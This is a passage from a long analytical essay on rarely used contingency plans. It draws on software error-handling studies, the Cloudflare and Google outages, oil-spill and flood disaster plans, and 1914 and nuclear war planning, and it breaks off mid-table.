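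The complex faults look more like the gaps in the engineer's pump plan. A computer with faulty memory misread almost every block of data it fetched and reported each one as corrupt. The central server accepted the reports without checking the stored copies, and marked good data as permanently unreadable. That response made sense for an occasional damaged block. As with the blown fuse in the flooded control room, the trigger was met in circumstances that the branch's writers had not considered.

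The 92 percent figure does not mean that error handlers usually fail. Designers build these systems to survive individual faults, so a minor error seldom becomes a catastrophe unless its handler also fails. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their sample leaves out the errors that handlers dealt with correctly. Wrong handling contributed to only 25 percent of the 150 less serious failures. An older study they cite, of an IBM operating system in the late 1980s, attributed 36 percent of the high-impact failures to faulty recovery.

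Counting by root cause also gives a much lower figure. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) attributes 6.3 percent of incidents to faulty exception handling. Yuan and colleagues instead asked whether a handler made matters worse after any kind of initial fault.

The researchers' more useful finding was that many of the mistakes were simple. To find more, they wrote Aspirator, a program that reads code without running it and flags handlers that are empty, unfinished or shut everything down too readily. They ran it on nine systems containing 36,745 handlers. It found 121 bugs and 379 doubtful practices, and gave 115 false alarms. They reported 171 of the problems to the developers, who confirmed or fixed 143 and rejected 17. Aspirator would also have caught the faults behind a third of the catastrophic failures in four of the five systems they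 had studied.

Aspirator flagged fewer than 2 percent of the handlers for these obvious mistakes, but it cannot check whether the action a handler takes is correct.

Several empty handlers contained comments explaining that the error would never happen. In one case it could happen if a number grew too large, and ignoring it could have lost data. Yuan and colleagues then ran Aspirator on its own code and found five empty handlers, which they had put there only to make the program compile.

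### Trying again

The simplest response to an error is to repeat the action. Stoica, Sethi and colleagues (2024), in *If At First You Don’t Succeed, Try, Try, Again*, studied 70 bugs in code that does this, from eight open-source systems. The bugs divided almost equally among three decisions:

- **Whether to retry (36 percent).** The database HBase relies on a separate program called ZooKeeper. An upgrade to ZooKeeper introduced a new temporary error, but for more than a year nobody added it to HBase's list of errors worth retrying.
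- **When to retry, and how often (33 percent).** One system let its users set a maximum number of attempts. If somebody entered a negative number, the system never stopped trying.
- **How to retry (31 percent).** When HBase empties a table, it creates a new set of files. If it failed partway through, the second attempt also failed, because the files from the first were in the way.

The HBase upgrade clearly shows how a branch can go out of date without anyone changing it. The leftover files show that making a step safe to repeat is only part of recovering from a failure. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) examines this distinction in a fault-injection study of actions by AI agents.

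Developers had tested these systems heavily, but their tests rarely triggered retries. Stoica (2025) found in *Principles and Tool Support for Detecting Latent Bugs in Modern Software Systems* that about 10 percent of the automated tests covered code that could retry, ranging from 4 to 27 percent across the systems. Even in those tests, the temporary errors that trigger a retry almost never occurred.

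Stoica and colleagues therefore built a tool, Wasabi, that forces the errors to happen during existing tests. It injects an error once to see whether the program carries on correctly after a second attempt, and 100 times in a row to see whether the program waits between attempts and eventually gives up. These tests exposed 42 bugs. Reading the code, partly with the language model GPT-4, exposed 87. Since 20 bugs appeared in both lists, the total was 109. The researchers had to check 191 reports by hand to confirm them.

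A retry that works well for one program can do harm when many programs use it at once. If each attempt fails with probability p, a caller that may retry n times sends 1 + p + p² + … + pⁿ requests on average. With p = 0.5 and three retries, that is 1.875 requests instead of one. If three services in a chain all retry this way, the last can receive up to 1.875³, or about 6.6, times its normal load when requests are already failing.

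*Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* (Mehan and Saluja, 2026) tested this in a simulated chain of five services. The load rose by at most about a third, far less than the formula allows, because services rejected requests when their queues were full. Even so, when 60 percent of requests failed in three of the services, retries lowered the share of users' requests that succeeded from 55.4 percent to 41.5 percent. All the simulated scenarios involved heavy failures, so the results don't show that retrying after an isolated failure is harmful.

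Mehan and Saluja also found 113 retry settings in 23 open-source Python projects, of which 31 percent had no wait between attempts. Randomising the delay stops many callers from trying again at the same moment, but only one setting did this. A single project supplied 23 of the settings, so the percentages are rough.

### Cloudflare's emergency switch

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors and blocks malicious traffic. On 5 December 2025, its staff used an emergency switch they had used several times before, and they followed its written procedure correctly. Using the switch caused an outage that affected customers who accounted for about 28 percent of the web traffic Cloudflare carried.

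Cloudflare (2025) published an account the same day. To protect customers against a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites, its engineers were gradually rolling out a change to inspect larger portions of each incoming request. An internal tool for testing new security rules could not handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at the time and it had no effect on customers, so the engineers turned it off through a system that sends changes to every server within seconds.

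Each of Cloudflare's security rules selects some traffic and applies an action to it, such as "block" or "log". The action "execute" runs another set of rules. The testing tool relied on an "execute" rule, and nobody had ever used the emergency switch on one.

The software then did two things for each request:

1. It went through the rules and skipped the one that the engineers had turned off, as intended.
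2. It collected the results. For every rule whose action was "execute", it opened the record of that rule's execution and filled in what the inner rules had found.

The skipped rule was still labelled "execute", but it had no such record because it had never run. When the program tried to write to the missing record, it stopped with an error and sent the visitor an error code instead of the website. The second step checked the rule's type, but it should also have checked that the rule had run.

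The change went out at 08:47 UTC and reached the whole network a minute later. Automatic alerts led staff to declare an incident at 08:50. They reversed the change at 09:11, and traffic was back to normal at 09:12, about 25 minutes after the trouble began.

The bug had been in the code for many years. Every earlier use of the switch had succeeded, and a monthly test on an ordinary rule would have too, so the standby formula would have produced a reassuring result. An approver told that a branch has worked before needs to ask whether the conditions then were similar to those in which it will be used next.

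Only customers on an older version of Cloudflare's software lost service. The newer version, written in the programming language Rust, did not have the error, and Cloudflare points out that languages with strict type checking prevent such mistakes. But a Rust program had failed in the company's longer outage on 18 November because it had no branch for handling an operation that failed.

A prepared switch can also help engineers respond to a failure. Google's cloud services failed on 12 June 2025. According to the company's explanation, quoted by Willison (2025), Google had introduced new code region by region, but only a particular policy change could trigger the faulty part, and nobody made such a change during the rollout. When somebody did, two weeks later, the program crashed. Google had shipped the code with a "red button" for turning it off (Congdon, 2025, *When Red Buttons Arent Enough*).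 Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and had deployed the switch within 40, according to Cyber Security News.

Both cases also show the limits of a gradual rollout. It protects against a bad change only if the change takes effect while people are watching, and Cloudflare's switch bypassed the gradual rollout.

### Amazon's case against fallback modes

Jacob Gabrielson, an engineer at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, argues that systems are usually better off without a separate emergency mode. He defines a fallback as a different way of getting the same result, unlike failover, which repeats the task on another copy of the same system.

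His main example is an outage from around 2001. Amazon's shopping site had begun to show shipping times beside each product. The times came from a supply chain database that could not keep up with the site's traffic, so each web server kept recent results in a cache. If its cache failed, the server queried the database directly. This worked for months. Then all the caches failed at about the same time, every server queried the database, and the database locked up. The whole website went down, and so did Amazon's warehouses worldwide, which needed the same database.

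Without the fallback, customers would only have seen pages without shipping times. The engineers had built the cache because the database could not handle the full load, but they then wrote a fallback branch that sent the full load to the database. Testing the failure of one cache would not have revealed the problem.

Gabrielson's other objection is that a fallback is normally worse than the main method in some way, or people would use it all the time. Switching to it adds a second problem to the first. Amazon prefers these alternatives:

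- Spend the effort on making the main method more reliable.
- Return the error to the program that made the request, which can decide whether to try again.
- Deliver data before anyone needs it. AWS sends security credentials to its servers in advance, and they stay valid for many hours, so a short interruption in delivery does no harm.
- Run both methods all the time and use the answers from each. A fault in either then shows up on an ordinary day.

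This advice is persuasive for services that have the capacity to do the same work twice, although it rests on one company's experience and Gabrielson gives no figures on how often fallbacks help. It cannot be applied to many plans. Gabrielson himself mentions an airport where staff have to write flight times on whiteboards when the display boards fail. Passengers need this fallback to find their gates, but it is too slow and prone to mistakes for an airport to use every day just to keep staff in practice.

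Cloudflare has added fallbacks since its outages. According to its account of the work it had finished by spring 2026, a server that receives a configuration file it cannot read now keeps using the last good one. If there is no good one, the server either lets traffic through with reduced functions or stops it, depending on what engineers have chosen for that service. Keeping the last good file resembles Amazon's advice to keep data close at hand. The code that detects a bad file and switches to the old one is still a branch that will rarely run, so it needs testing like any other.

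### Breaking things on purpose

Gabrielson advises using an essential fallback as often as possible in normal operation. If it isn't used routinely, somebody has to create the emergency deliberately, as Apollo's training staff did when they tested flight rules in simulation.

Testing rarely used branches in software can take little effort. Yuan and colleagues found that small automated tests could reproduce 77 percent of the 198 failures they studied, and that 98 percent needed no more than three computers to reproduce. They recommend starting from each error handler and working out a test that reaches it. Breaking parts at random is less reliable because many of the failures required several events in a particular order.

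Physical equipment can be tested too often. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare list the drawbacks of testing as wear, new defects that inspectors introduce, and mistakes such as taking the wrong component out of service. The equipment may also be unavailable during the test. If equipment fails at a rate λ and is tested at intervals of τ, with each test taking a time T, the average chance that it is unavailable is roughly λτ/2 + T/τ, which is smallest when τ = √(2T/λ). For a generator that fails once in ten years and takes four hours to test, the best interval is about five weeks, which leaves it unavailable just under 1 percent of the time. Weekly tests would raise this to about 2.5 percent.

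Staff need practice with emergency procedures as well as the tools to carry them out. Cloudflare admits in *Code Orange* (2025), the recovery plan it published two weeks after the December outage, that in both outages its security systems kept staff from the tools they needed for the repair. The company had emergency procedures for bypassing these controls, but only a handful of people could use them. It has since built backup access for 18 important services. On 7 April 2026, after exercises with small teams, it held a drill for more than 200 staff. Cloudflare does not report what went wrong in the drill or how long people took, so outsiders cannot easily judge its value.

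### What published post-mortems leave out

Cloudflare's account of the 5 December incident shows 21 minutes between declaring the incident and reversing the change, but it does not mention the trouble with access or that security controls contributed to the delay. Companies write these reports about themselves, often within days, and choose what to include.

Companies also choose which events to report. AWS promises a public summary only when a problem has a broad and significant effect on customers. Its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* covers an event in October 2025 that lasted more than 14 hours and affected customers in three separate periods. A failure that a backup handled within seconds would not qualify, so these summaries have the same bias towards disasters as accident reports.

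Yuan and colleagues avoided some of this bias by sampling from developers' own records of open-source systems, but they could not do this for large internet companies, whose records are private. Cloudflare reports that it had used its emergency switch successfully "on a number of occasions" before December 2025. It does not give the exact number, so nobody outside the company can work out how often the switch fails.

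## What emergency plans promised and what happened in disasters

The engineer wrote her pump plan for the technician who would use it. An oil company writes its spill plan partly for the regulator who decides whether the company may operate, and if no large spill ever happens, the regulator may be the plan's most important reader. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke argues that organisations facing rare and poorly understood disasters often write "fantasy documents", plans that have little chance of working but reassure people that somebody is in control.

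One of his examples is the US Postal Service's plan for nuclear war, which Guillén (2001) describes in a review of the book. The plan covered transport, lines of command and replacements for managers who had died. Members of Congress asked who would still be writing letters.

### How such plans come about

Clarke thinks planners often treat a rare disaster as a larger version of a familiar one. Electricity companies regularly repair storm damage, so they based their plans for nuclear accidents on plans that had worked in storms. But emergency workers who would stay at their posts in a storm might leave during a radiation leak to look after their families.

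He also argues that these plans emerge from conflicts among companies, regulators, local governments, courts and protesters, not simply from companies trying to deceive the public. The Shoreham nuclear power station on Long Island, New York, is an example. After Three Mile Island, American regulators required evacuation plans for nuclear stations. The local county concluded that nobody could evacuate the area safely and refused to take part, so the station's owner wrote a plan that used its own employees to direct traffic. The station never entered commercial operation. Clarke and Perrow use this case to argue that organisations justify complex systems, to themselves as well as to others, with plans based on little or no experience.

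An honest plan can be politically difficult. In an interview with Grist (2010), Clarke said there was no effective response to a large oil spill on the open sea, but a company admitting this would give its opponents an opportunity.

Guillén's main criticism is that Clarke never settles whether fantasy documents are harmful or simply have no effect. In parts of the book, they seem not to affect daily work, but towards the end Clarke argues that they make organisations less vigilant and less willing to learn. Guillén suspects the second view is correct but wanted better evidence for it.

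### The Exxon Valdez: a branch for almost exactly this event

On 24 March 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 260,000 barrels of oil. Alyeska, a company owned by seven oil companies, ran the pipeline that supplied the port and was responsible for the first response. The state had approved Alyeska's 248-page spill plan. According to Alyeska's testimony in the files of the Alaska House Resources Committee, the US Interior Department had also approved it.

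The plan included a scenario for a spill of 200,000 barrels. Skinner and Reilly (1989), in *The Exxon Valdez Oil Spill*, their report to the president, called it remarkably similar to what happened. An analyst measuring coverage would therefore count the spill as covered. Clarke, in *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill*, compared the scenario's assumptions with events:

| | Alyeska's scenario | What happened |
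|---|---|---|
| Weather | Good visibility and winds of 5 knots | Calm at first, then winds of 70 miles per hour by the third day |
| First equipment | On site within 5 hours | On site after more than 10 hours |
| Dispersant, a chemical that breaks up oil | Apparently at work within 9 to 17 hours | 4,000 gallons on hand, when the spill needed nearly 500,000 |
| Coordination | Every organisation knows its role | Confusion over who was in charge |

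For a large spill, Alyeska expected to recover half the oil at sea and leave only 5 percent in the environment. It assumed lighter winds for that spill than for a much smaller one in the same plan.

The scenario came from the kind of conflict Clarke describes. State officials insisted on including a large spill, over Alyeska's strong objections. The company then supplied two pages of detail and called such a spill highly unlikely. Clarke thinks greed is only part of the explanation, because the state accepted these pages and the Coast Guard had cut back its monitoring of ships in the area.

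Everyone involved also drew confidence from experience. The Alaska Oil Spill Commission (1990) counted more than 8,700 safe tanker voyages in 12 years. But by a statistical rule of thumb, when a record shows no failures, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as three divided by the number of trials. Here, that is about one major spill in 2,900 voyages, or one every four years at about 725 voyages a year.

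Some people believed that a faster response could have contained the oil during the first two calm days. Clarke doubts that any amount of boom (floating barrier) could have held such a large slick. Local fishers asked Exxon and the state to protect an important salmon hatchery at Sawmill Bay, without success, then protected it themselves by pooling their money and buying boom from as far away as Japan and Europe.

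Skinner and Reilly judged that the plans "arguably served to reinforce a dangerous complacency". They were right to say "arguably", because 8,700 safe voyages could have made people complacent even if there had been no plans.

### Deepwater Horizon: capacity on paper

The industry made tankers safer after 1989. In April 2010, an oil well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. The well took 87 days to control and released an estimated 4.9 million barrels of oil. Terry Garcia, a member of the commission that investigated the spill, told National Geographic (2011) that the tanker improvements had paid off, but that industry and government had failed to anticipate new risks.

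AP's *BP Spill Response Plans Severely Flawed* reported that BP's 582-page regional spill plan named a wildlife expert who had died in 2005 and listed walruses, which do not live near the Gulf, among the sensitive local species. Walruses appeared in the plans of four oil companies, according to an account of a congressional hearing republished by SEJ, a society of environmental journalists, and the regulator had approved all the plans.

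The plan's larger faults were harder to spot. BP had no tested way to stop a deepwater blowout except to drill a relief well, which takes months, according to a passage published by IADC, the drilling contractors' association. BP also claimed that its contractors could recover nearly 500,000 barrels of oil a day, almost nine times the average of about 56,000 barrels a day that the well released.

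Skimmers and other mechanical equipment removed only 3 or 4 percent of the oil, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Deepwater Horizon ISPR Final Report*. That is 150,000 to 200,000 barrels over the whole spill, less than half of what the plan promised for a single day. A lack of skimmers did not cause the shortfall, since there was more equipment on the scene than the plan required. Planners counted each skimmer's capacity as 20 percent of the maximum it could pump, regardless of how much oil it was likely to encounter. A skimmer rated at 10,000 barrels a day therefore counted as 2,000.

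Regulators had also approved dispersants in advance, so the official in charge could use them without asking again. Responders applied 1.84 million gallons, some of it at the wellhead on the seabed. The public became alarmed about the volume and toxicity, and the federal environmental agency stepped in. Spraying stopped for a time, which may have let more oil reach the coast. The Coast Guard's reviewers accepted that perhaps nobody would have foreseen use on the seabed, but thought officials should have set limits on volume and toxicity long before. An advance approval that doesn't limit how much the executor may do can fail when the executor does far more than the approver imagined.

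BP's plan gave responders little help, but it had helped BP get permission to drill. Greenwire's *Industry Claims of ‘Proven’ Technology Went Unchallenged at MMS* (2010) found that most of about three dozen companies drilling in deep water had won approval with similar claims. A fantasy document can therefore do harm before any emergency by persuading an approver to accept a danger that nobody can control.

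### Hurricane Katrina and the British pandemic plan

Officials in Louisiana had foreseen a disaster like Hurricane Katrina before it struck on 29 August 2005. In July 2004, they spent several days working through a simulated hurricane that flooded New Orleans. The city's planners also knew that about 100,000 residents had no transport of their own.

More than a million people left the region beforehand, mostly by car. After long jams during a hurricane the year before, the state had redesigned its system for opening both sides of the motorways to outbound traffic. Tens of thousands of people without cars stayed behind. A Senate committee later found that a new version of the state's plan had made the transport department responsible for moving them, but that the department had not prepared to do so. The comparison is not entirely fair, because moving people without cars is harder, but the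 state had tried out and corrected only the traffic part of its plan in a real evacuation.

The UK's 2011 pandemic strategy was written for influenza. It assumed that nobody could stop a new virus from spreading, so it concentrated on treating the sick and coping with deaths. A 2016 exercise on MERS, a coronavirus, raised questions about quarantine and contact tracing, but its lessons did not lead to a new strategy. When Covid-19 arrived, ministers largely abandoned the strategy and turned to lockdowns, for which they had no plan. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

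Clarke's theory fits this case only partly. As it predicts, the planners used a familiar disease as a model for unfamiliar ones. But they expected that a severe influenza pandemic could kill hundreds of thousands of people, which is not a reassuring message. They seem to have planned seriously for influenza and then relied on that plan for other diseases.

### Camp Mystic: an instruction to wait

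On 4 July 2025, a flash flood killed 25 campers, two counselors and the co-executive director at Camp Mystic, a girls' summer camp beside the Guadalupe River in Texas. Fortune (2025) reported that state inspectors had approved the camp's emergency planning two days before the flood. But the Texas Senate and House General Investigating Committees' *Report on the Camp Mystic Flood Disaster of July 4, 2025* (2026) found that the camp had no written plan that met state requirements.

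State rules required an evacuation procedure for every occupied building and specific duties for every staff member. The camp's one-page sheet told campers to stay in their cabins during a flood and wait for instructions. This plan depended on the cabins remaining safe and on somebody being able to reach them. The cabins had no phones or radios, and nobody used the camp's loudspeakers.

Staying put had some logic, because ten campers drowned in 1987 when floodwater caught a bus evacuating another camp in the area. But at Camp Mystic, higher ground was a very short walk away.

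The National Weather Service issued a flash flood warning at 1:14 a.m. At about 2:30, counselors from the two cabins nearest the river ran to the office to report water coming in. The director, Dick Eastland, and his son Edward decided the water was runoff from a hill, took the counselors back and told them to put down towels. Shortly after 3:00, the Eastlands and a night watchman began moving campers by vehicle, a few cabins at a time. The investigators concluded that everyone could have walked to safety up to that point. At least 39 other adults were on that side of the camp, but none had an assigned role in an evacuation.

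Some counselors led their campers out on their own initiative. Counselors in four cabins waited, as the sheet instructed, until the water was too high to walk through, and almost all the campers who died came from three of these cabins. The sheet did harm because people followed it, which is not the kind of harm Guillén had in mind, although the investigators also describe a camp culture that valued obedience over individual judgement.

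Kerr County had a better plan. A flash flood warning was a trigger for "High Readiness", which could include evacuating low-lying areas. The warning came and the plan suited the situation, but no one was on duty to carry it out. The county judge was away, and the emergency coordinator was ill and asleep, with nobody standing in for him.

The camp could also have used the flash flood warning as a trigger to walk uphill. The area had received only two such warnings during camp season in nearly 18 years, so people would have lost very little sleep by doing this every time.

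### Evidence from more than one disaster

Like accident reports, these cases over-represent failures. Alaska's regulators approved spill plans for more than 450 ships and facilities, and few people have heard of any except Alyeska's. Skinner and Reilly considered the national spill plan adequate for almost all spills. Official inquiries also have biases. Birkland (2009) argues in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents* that governments often publish lists of lessons mainly to prove that they have done something.

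After Hurricane Katrina, the US government reviewed the emergency plans of all 56 states and territories and 75 large cities. Reviewers with emergency management experience visited each place, and the final report in 2006 concluded that most plans were not fully adequate for a catastrophe. The review included plans whether or not they had failed, but it measured the reviewers' opinions of the plans rather than how they performed.

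Few studies connect the quality of plans with later harm. Nelson and French (2002) found less damage to houses in the 1994 Northridge earthquake in California where local governments had better earthquake policies in their development plans. Those plans worked by changing what people built beforehand, so the result is little evidence of how well instructions for use during an emergency work.

Covid-19 was a larger test, because outside experts had scored nearly every country's preparedness in 2019 and ranked the United States first and the UK second. A 2022 *Lancet* study of 177 countries found no meaningful link between such scores and infection rates. Ledesma and colleagues (2023) adjusted for countries' age structures and unreported deaths, and found that better-prepared countries generally had lower excess mortality, though the United States was an exception. Preparedness probably helped,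 but the scores covered laboratories and health systems as well as plans.

Realistic planning has helped in some disasters. When United Flight 232 broke up at Sioux City in 1989, rescuers were already waiting at the airport, where they had rehearsed the crash of a large airliner two years earlier. They were also lucky to have more than half an hour's warning and National Guard members on duty. In Kamaishi, Japan, teachers had trained children to run uphill after an earthquake and not to trust official flood maps. When the tsunami came in 2011, pupils from two schools reached their designated refuge, decided it was too low and kept climbing. Nearly all of the city's roughly 3,000 schoolchildren survived.

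The Kamaishi pupils departed from the plan, but their training had prepared them to do so. Emergency management researchers, including Perry and Lindell (2003), argue that planning matters more than the document it produces, because people learn what others can do and whom to call. The Coast Guard's review of Deepwater Horizon indirectly supports this view, although good planning cannot make up for missing equipment. The planning committee for New Orleans had met only seven times in ten years, and apparently no local government ever attended. During the spill, local politicians who did not know the national plan put pressure on the response. The reviewers thought better preparation might have avoided this.

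### What an approver can check

An approver can ask where each resource is today. Alyeska's plan relied on a barge to carry boom to a spill. On the night of the accident, the boom was ashore because the company was about to replace the barge, and reloading the barge delayed the response by about ten hours. Skinner and Reilly also found that nobody knew how much equipment was in the state until the response had begun. An approver can also ask where the people in the plan are, and who takes over when the person in charge is asleep.

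A record of exercises is useful only if it shows what changed afterwards. Alyeska had held several exercises. According to one critique, its coordinator needed to be at the scene of a spill, but when a real spill happened, he did not go there with the Coast Guard.

A mention of walruses in a plan for the Gulf of Mexico is a quick sign that the plan wasn't written for the Gulf. Unstated assumptions are harder to check, but an approver can ask the planner to go through the scenario again with one condition changed, such as stronger wind, a dead phone line or water in the shelter.

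The approver also needs enough expertise to judge the answers. The Texas health department sent an inspector trained in food safety to Camp Mystic, and investigators heard testimony that the inspection amounted to a "check-off". The state now does a technical review of each camp's evacuation plan. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that lawmakers believe their new laws address every deficiency except counselors' inability to reach the camp's owners during the flood.

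Sometimes no response will work, and an honest planner would have to admit it. The Alaska Oil Spill Commission called methods for cleaning up spills "primitive and inadequate" and put prevention first. Asking for a more detailed plan may then only produce a longer fantasy document. The approver has to decide whether to allow the activity at all, knowing that nobody will be able to repair the damage from a serious accident.

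## What military archives and doctrine show about war plans

A war plan may offer the leader who approves it several courses of action, but each needs its own trains, fuel, food or target data, which someone has to prepare beforehand. Alyeska's plan for an Alaskan oil spill had the same difficulty on a smaller scale, because it relied on a barge that had no boom on board when the spill happened. Many old war plans and related papers are now public, so historians can compare the choices leaders thought they had with what their forces could actually do.

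### Branches, sequels and decision points

In US joint doctrine, which the armed services share, branches are options for changing course during an operation, and sequels are options for following it up after success, stalemate or defeat. A decision point is a place or time at which the commander expects to make a key choice, and staff work out beforehand what information the commander will need.

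Suppose a brigade plans to cross a river by a bridge at noon. If the enemy destroys the bridge, the brigade's branch is to lay a portable one upstream. The trucks carrying the portable bridge need eight hours to get there and set it up, so the decision point is 4 a.m., and scouts must report before then. If the enemy destroys the bridge at 9 a.m., the trigger is met, but too late for a crossing at noon. The branch also reserves a portable bridge that another brigade may want. The sequels might be to pursue the enemy after a successful crossing, dig in after a stalemate, and withdraw to a ridge after a defeat.

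The 2017 edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Planning*, the main US planning manual, treats contingency plans as branches and sequels of existing campaign plans. It also requires commanders to offer several feasible options. NDU Press (2017) explains that strategic plans no longer use fixed phases because the president and the defense secretary need to be able to escalate or de-escalate. The Simons Center's *Joint Publication 5-0 updated* reports another revision of the manual in December 2020. Since 2019, the Joint Chiefs of Staff have described doctrine as official advice and the commander's judgement as paramount, so commanders have some freedom to depart from planned branches that don't fit the situation.

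### Germany's single timetable

In 1914, European armies went to war by train. HistoryNet reports that one German army corps needed 6,010 railcars in 280 trains. If a train left every ten minutes, the corps would occupy a railway line for about 47 hours. Redirecting it meant finding a free line, platforms for unloading horses and guns, and food at the other end, and rescheduling the other trains due on that track.

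Each deployment timetable covered only one case, and staff had to redo it regularly as units and railways changed. Until 1913, the German General Staff maintained an alternative plan that sent most of the army east against Russia. The staff's chief, Helmuth von Moltke, then stopped the yearly work on it. The remaining plan sent most of the army west against France and left a small force to hold off Russia.

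On the afternoon of 1 August 1914, Kaiser Wilhelm II ordered the German army and navy to prepare for war "in accordance with the mobilization plans" (German History in Documents and Images, *The Kaiser's Order for German Mobilization (August 1, 1914)*). His signature thus set the western deployment in motion.

The Kaiser recalled Moltke to the palace after the ambassador in London reported that Britain would keep France out of the war if Germany did not attack France. "So we simply march east with the whole army!" the Kaiser told him. Moltke replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men. He said the existing plan had taken a year of hard work and could not be changed once settled. If the Kaiser insisted, he would have a disorderly crowd of armed men without supplies. The Kaiser said that Moltke's uncle, who had led Prussia's armies to victory over France in 1870, would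 have given him a different answer.

Moltke also objected on strategic grounds that France was mobilizing too, and that an army marching into Russia would leave France free to attack from behind. He eventually persuaded the Kaiser to let the western deployment finish, after which Germany could move as many troops east as it liked. The railways could do this, as the army showed later that month when it sent two corps from the western front to East Prussia.

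The Kaiser did change one part of the plan. A German division was due to enter Luxembourg on the first day of mobilization to secure its railways, and the chancellor feared that this would ruin the British offer. Without consulting Moltke, the Kaiser ordered the division to halt. Moltke went home in tears and refused to sign the written confirmation. At about 11 p.m., the Kaiser showed him a telegram from King George V explaining that the ambassador must have misunderstood. The Kaiser told Moltke that he could now do what he wanted, and the division entered Luxembourg.

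The foreign ministry had raised the possibility of French neutrality years earlier. Moltke thought it so unlikely that he recommended declaring war on France immediately if its attitude was in doubt, and he decided not to plan a branch for it. A ready timetable for an eastern deployment would have given the Kaiser a real choice, but he might then have acted on a mistaken telegram and sent the army east while France was mobilizing against him.

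Moltke wrote this account after losing his command, while he was ill and without notes, and he warned that it might contain mistakes. He meant it only for his wife, so he had less reason to try to impress the public, but he still had reason to justify himself.

After the war, Staabs (1925) challenged Moltke's claim that the change was impossible, arguing in *Aufmarsch nach zwei Fronten* that Germany could have sent four armies east. According to HistoryNet, he calculated that this would have taken ten days. The magazine describes him as head of the army's railway department in 1914, but Wilhelm Groener held that post by then. Staabs had run the department earlier, so he knew the system but was also defending its reputation. His calculation suggests that Moltke exaggerated, but Staabs had years to work on it, and it does not show that officers could have produced such a timetable that night,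 with mobilization about to begin.

### Whether timetables caused the war

The British historian A. J. P. Taylor used this problem to explain the whole war. Margins' *War by Timetable* quotes him as writing that railway timetables had "imposed" the war on Europe's statesmen. RealClearBooks' *Who Really Started the First World War?* (2011) summarizes the idea that once governments issued mobilization orders, their contingency plans became unavoidable.

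The Russian case gives this some support. The Tsar's government first wanted to mobilize only against Austria-Hungary, but its military advisers said that it could not do so and had to mobilize along the whole western border, according to a review of James Joll's work in The New York Review of Books. Like the Kaiser, the Tsar wanted a smaller option and found that his staff had not properly prepared one. Joll nevertheless concluded that timetables alone did not cause the war.

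In Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2017), *New Light on 1914?*, Marc Trachtenberg denies that military schedules suddenly overwhelmed leaders who were close to a settlement. Russia's ministers agreed on preparations for war on 24 and 25 July and tried to keep them secret, which suggests they knew the risk. They also knew that Germany could not wait while Russia prepared, because it planned to defeat France before Russia could fully mobilize.

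Trachtenberg accepts that Russia's general mobilization on 30 July cut short a political process that might have produced an agreement. But he argues that military preparations had also started that process. Germany's chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, pressed Austria to negotiate only after he learned that Russia had begun to mobilize against Austria. The threat of war made a compromise more attractive but also made war more likely. In a reply, Dale Copeland objects that this treats the two sides as too similar, because he thinks Germany preferred a continental war to a negotiated settlement.

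Leaders also changed military plans for political reasons. The Tsar approved general mobilization on 29 July, withdrew it that evening and approved it again the next day. According to 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War*, the French president kept troops ten kilometres behind the border so that France would not look like the aggressor. Ham argues in *War by train timetable* that stopping trains already in motion was difficult but technically possible. Herwig writes in *The Marne, 1914* that no government cited an unstoppable timetable when it decided to go to war.

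This evidence counts against Taylor's stronger claim. According to the summary in *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*, Moltke accepted in late July that mobilizing against Russia would probably bring France in. The timetables had more influence on the kind of war that followed. Leaders who had chosen to risk war found they could not fight a smaller one, because nobody had kept the plans for it ready.

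### What the German archives can settle

Historians disagree about what Germany's plan was. In December 1905, Moltke's predecessor, Alfred von Schlieffen, wrote a memorandum describing a huge sweep through Belgium and the Netherlands to surround the French army. In the traditional account, Moltke inherited this plan and then weakened it. Terence Zuber argues that no such war plan existed and that Schlieffen wrote the memorandum to argue for a larger army. Zuber lists years of replies and counter-replies in one journal, including Gerhard Gross's *There Was a Schlieffen Plan*.

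Both sides accept that the memorandum used troops Germany did not have. Military History Online's *The Schlieffen Plan and a Two-Front War*, drawing on Gross and Robert Foley, describes it as an ideal for the future that also shaped the deployment plan Schlieffen passed on. That seems plausible, since a document written to argue for more soldiers can still influence how a general uses the soldiers he has. *War Planning* recommends thinking of planning as a continuous process instead of a single binding plan. It describes anxious, poorly informed planners who reversed decisions at the last minute and sometimes improvised major changes.

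The dispute persists partly because a British air raid destroyed most of the Prussian army's archive in April 1945. Even a complete archive could show only that an eastern timetable existed, when staff last revised it and what the Kaiser knew about it. Historians would still have no way to test whether the trains would have run on time, France would have stayed neutral or Russia would have backed down. They could only judge how plausible each outcome was by comparing it with what armies did elsewhere.

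### SIOP-62: one very large attack

Nuclear war planners had much less time. In 1960, the United States combined the separate target lists of its bombers, missiles and submarines into the first Single Integrated Operational Plan. Officials called it SIOP-62 because it covered fiscal year 1962. The National Security Archive, a research group that obtains secret government records, has published much of what outsiders know about it.

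The 1960 US nuclear war plan contained options, but they mostly depended on how long the forces had had to prepare. With more warning, more weapons would be ready for largely the same attack. A president who wanted to respond to the Soviet Union alone had no well-prepared way to do so. The National Security Archive's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) also gives estimates of 104 million deaths in China and 2.3 million in Poland. When officers heard the plan in December 1960, David Shoup, the head of the Marine Corps, reportedly objected that it would kill millions of Chinese people even if China had no part in the war.

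Part of the reason was the demand for near-certainty. The historian David Rosenberg found evidence that planners wanted as much as a 97 percent assurance of destroying the first 200 aiming points. Suppose each weapon has a 70 percent chance of reaching and destroying its target, independently of the others:

| Weapons aimed at one target | Chance of destroying it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 2 | 91% |
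| 3 | 97.3% |

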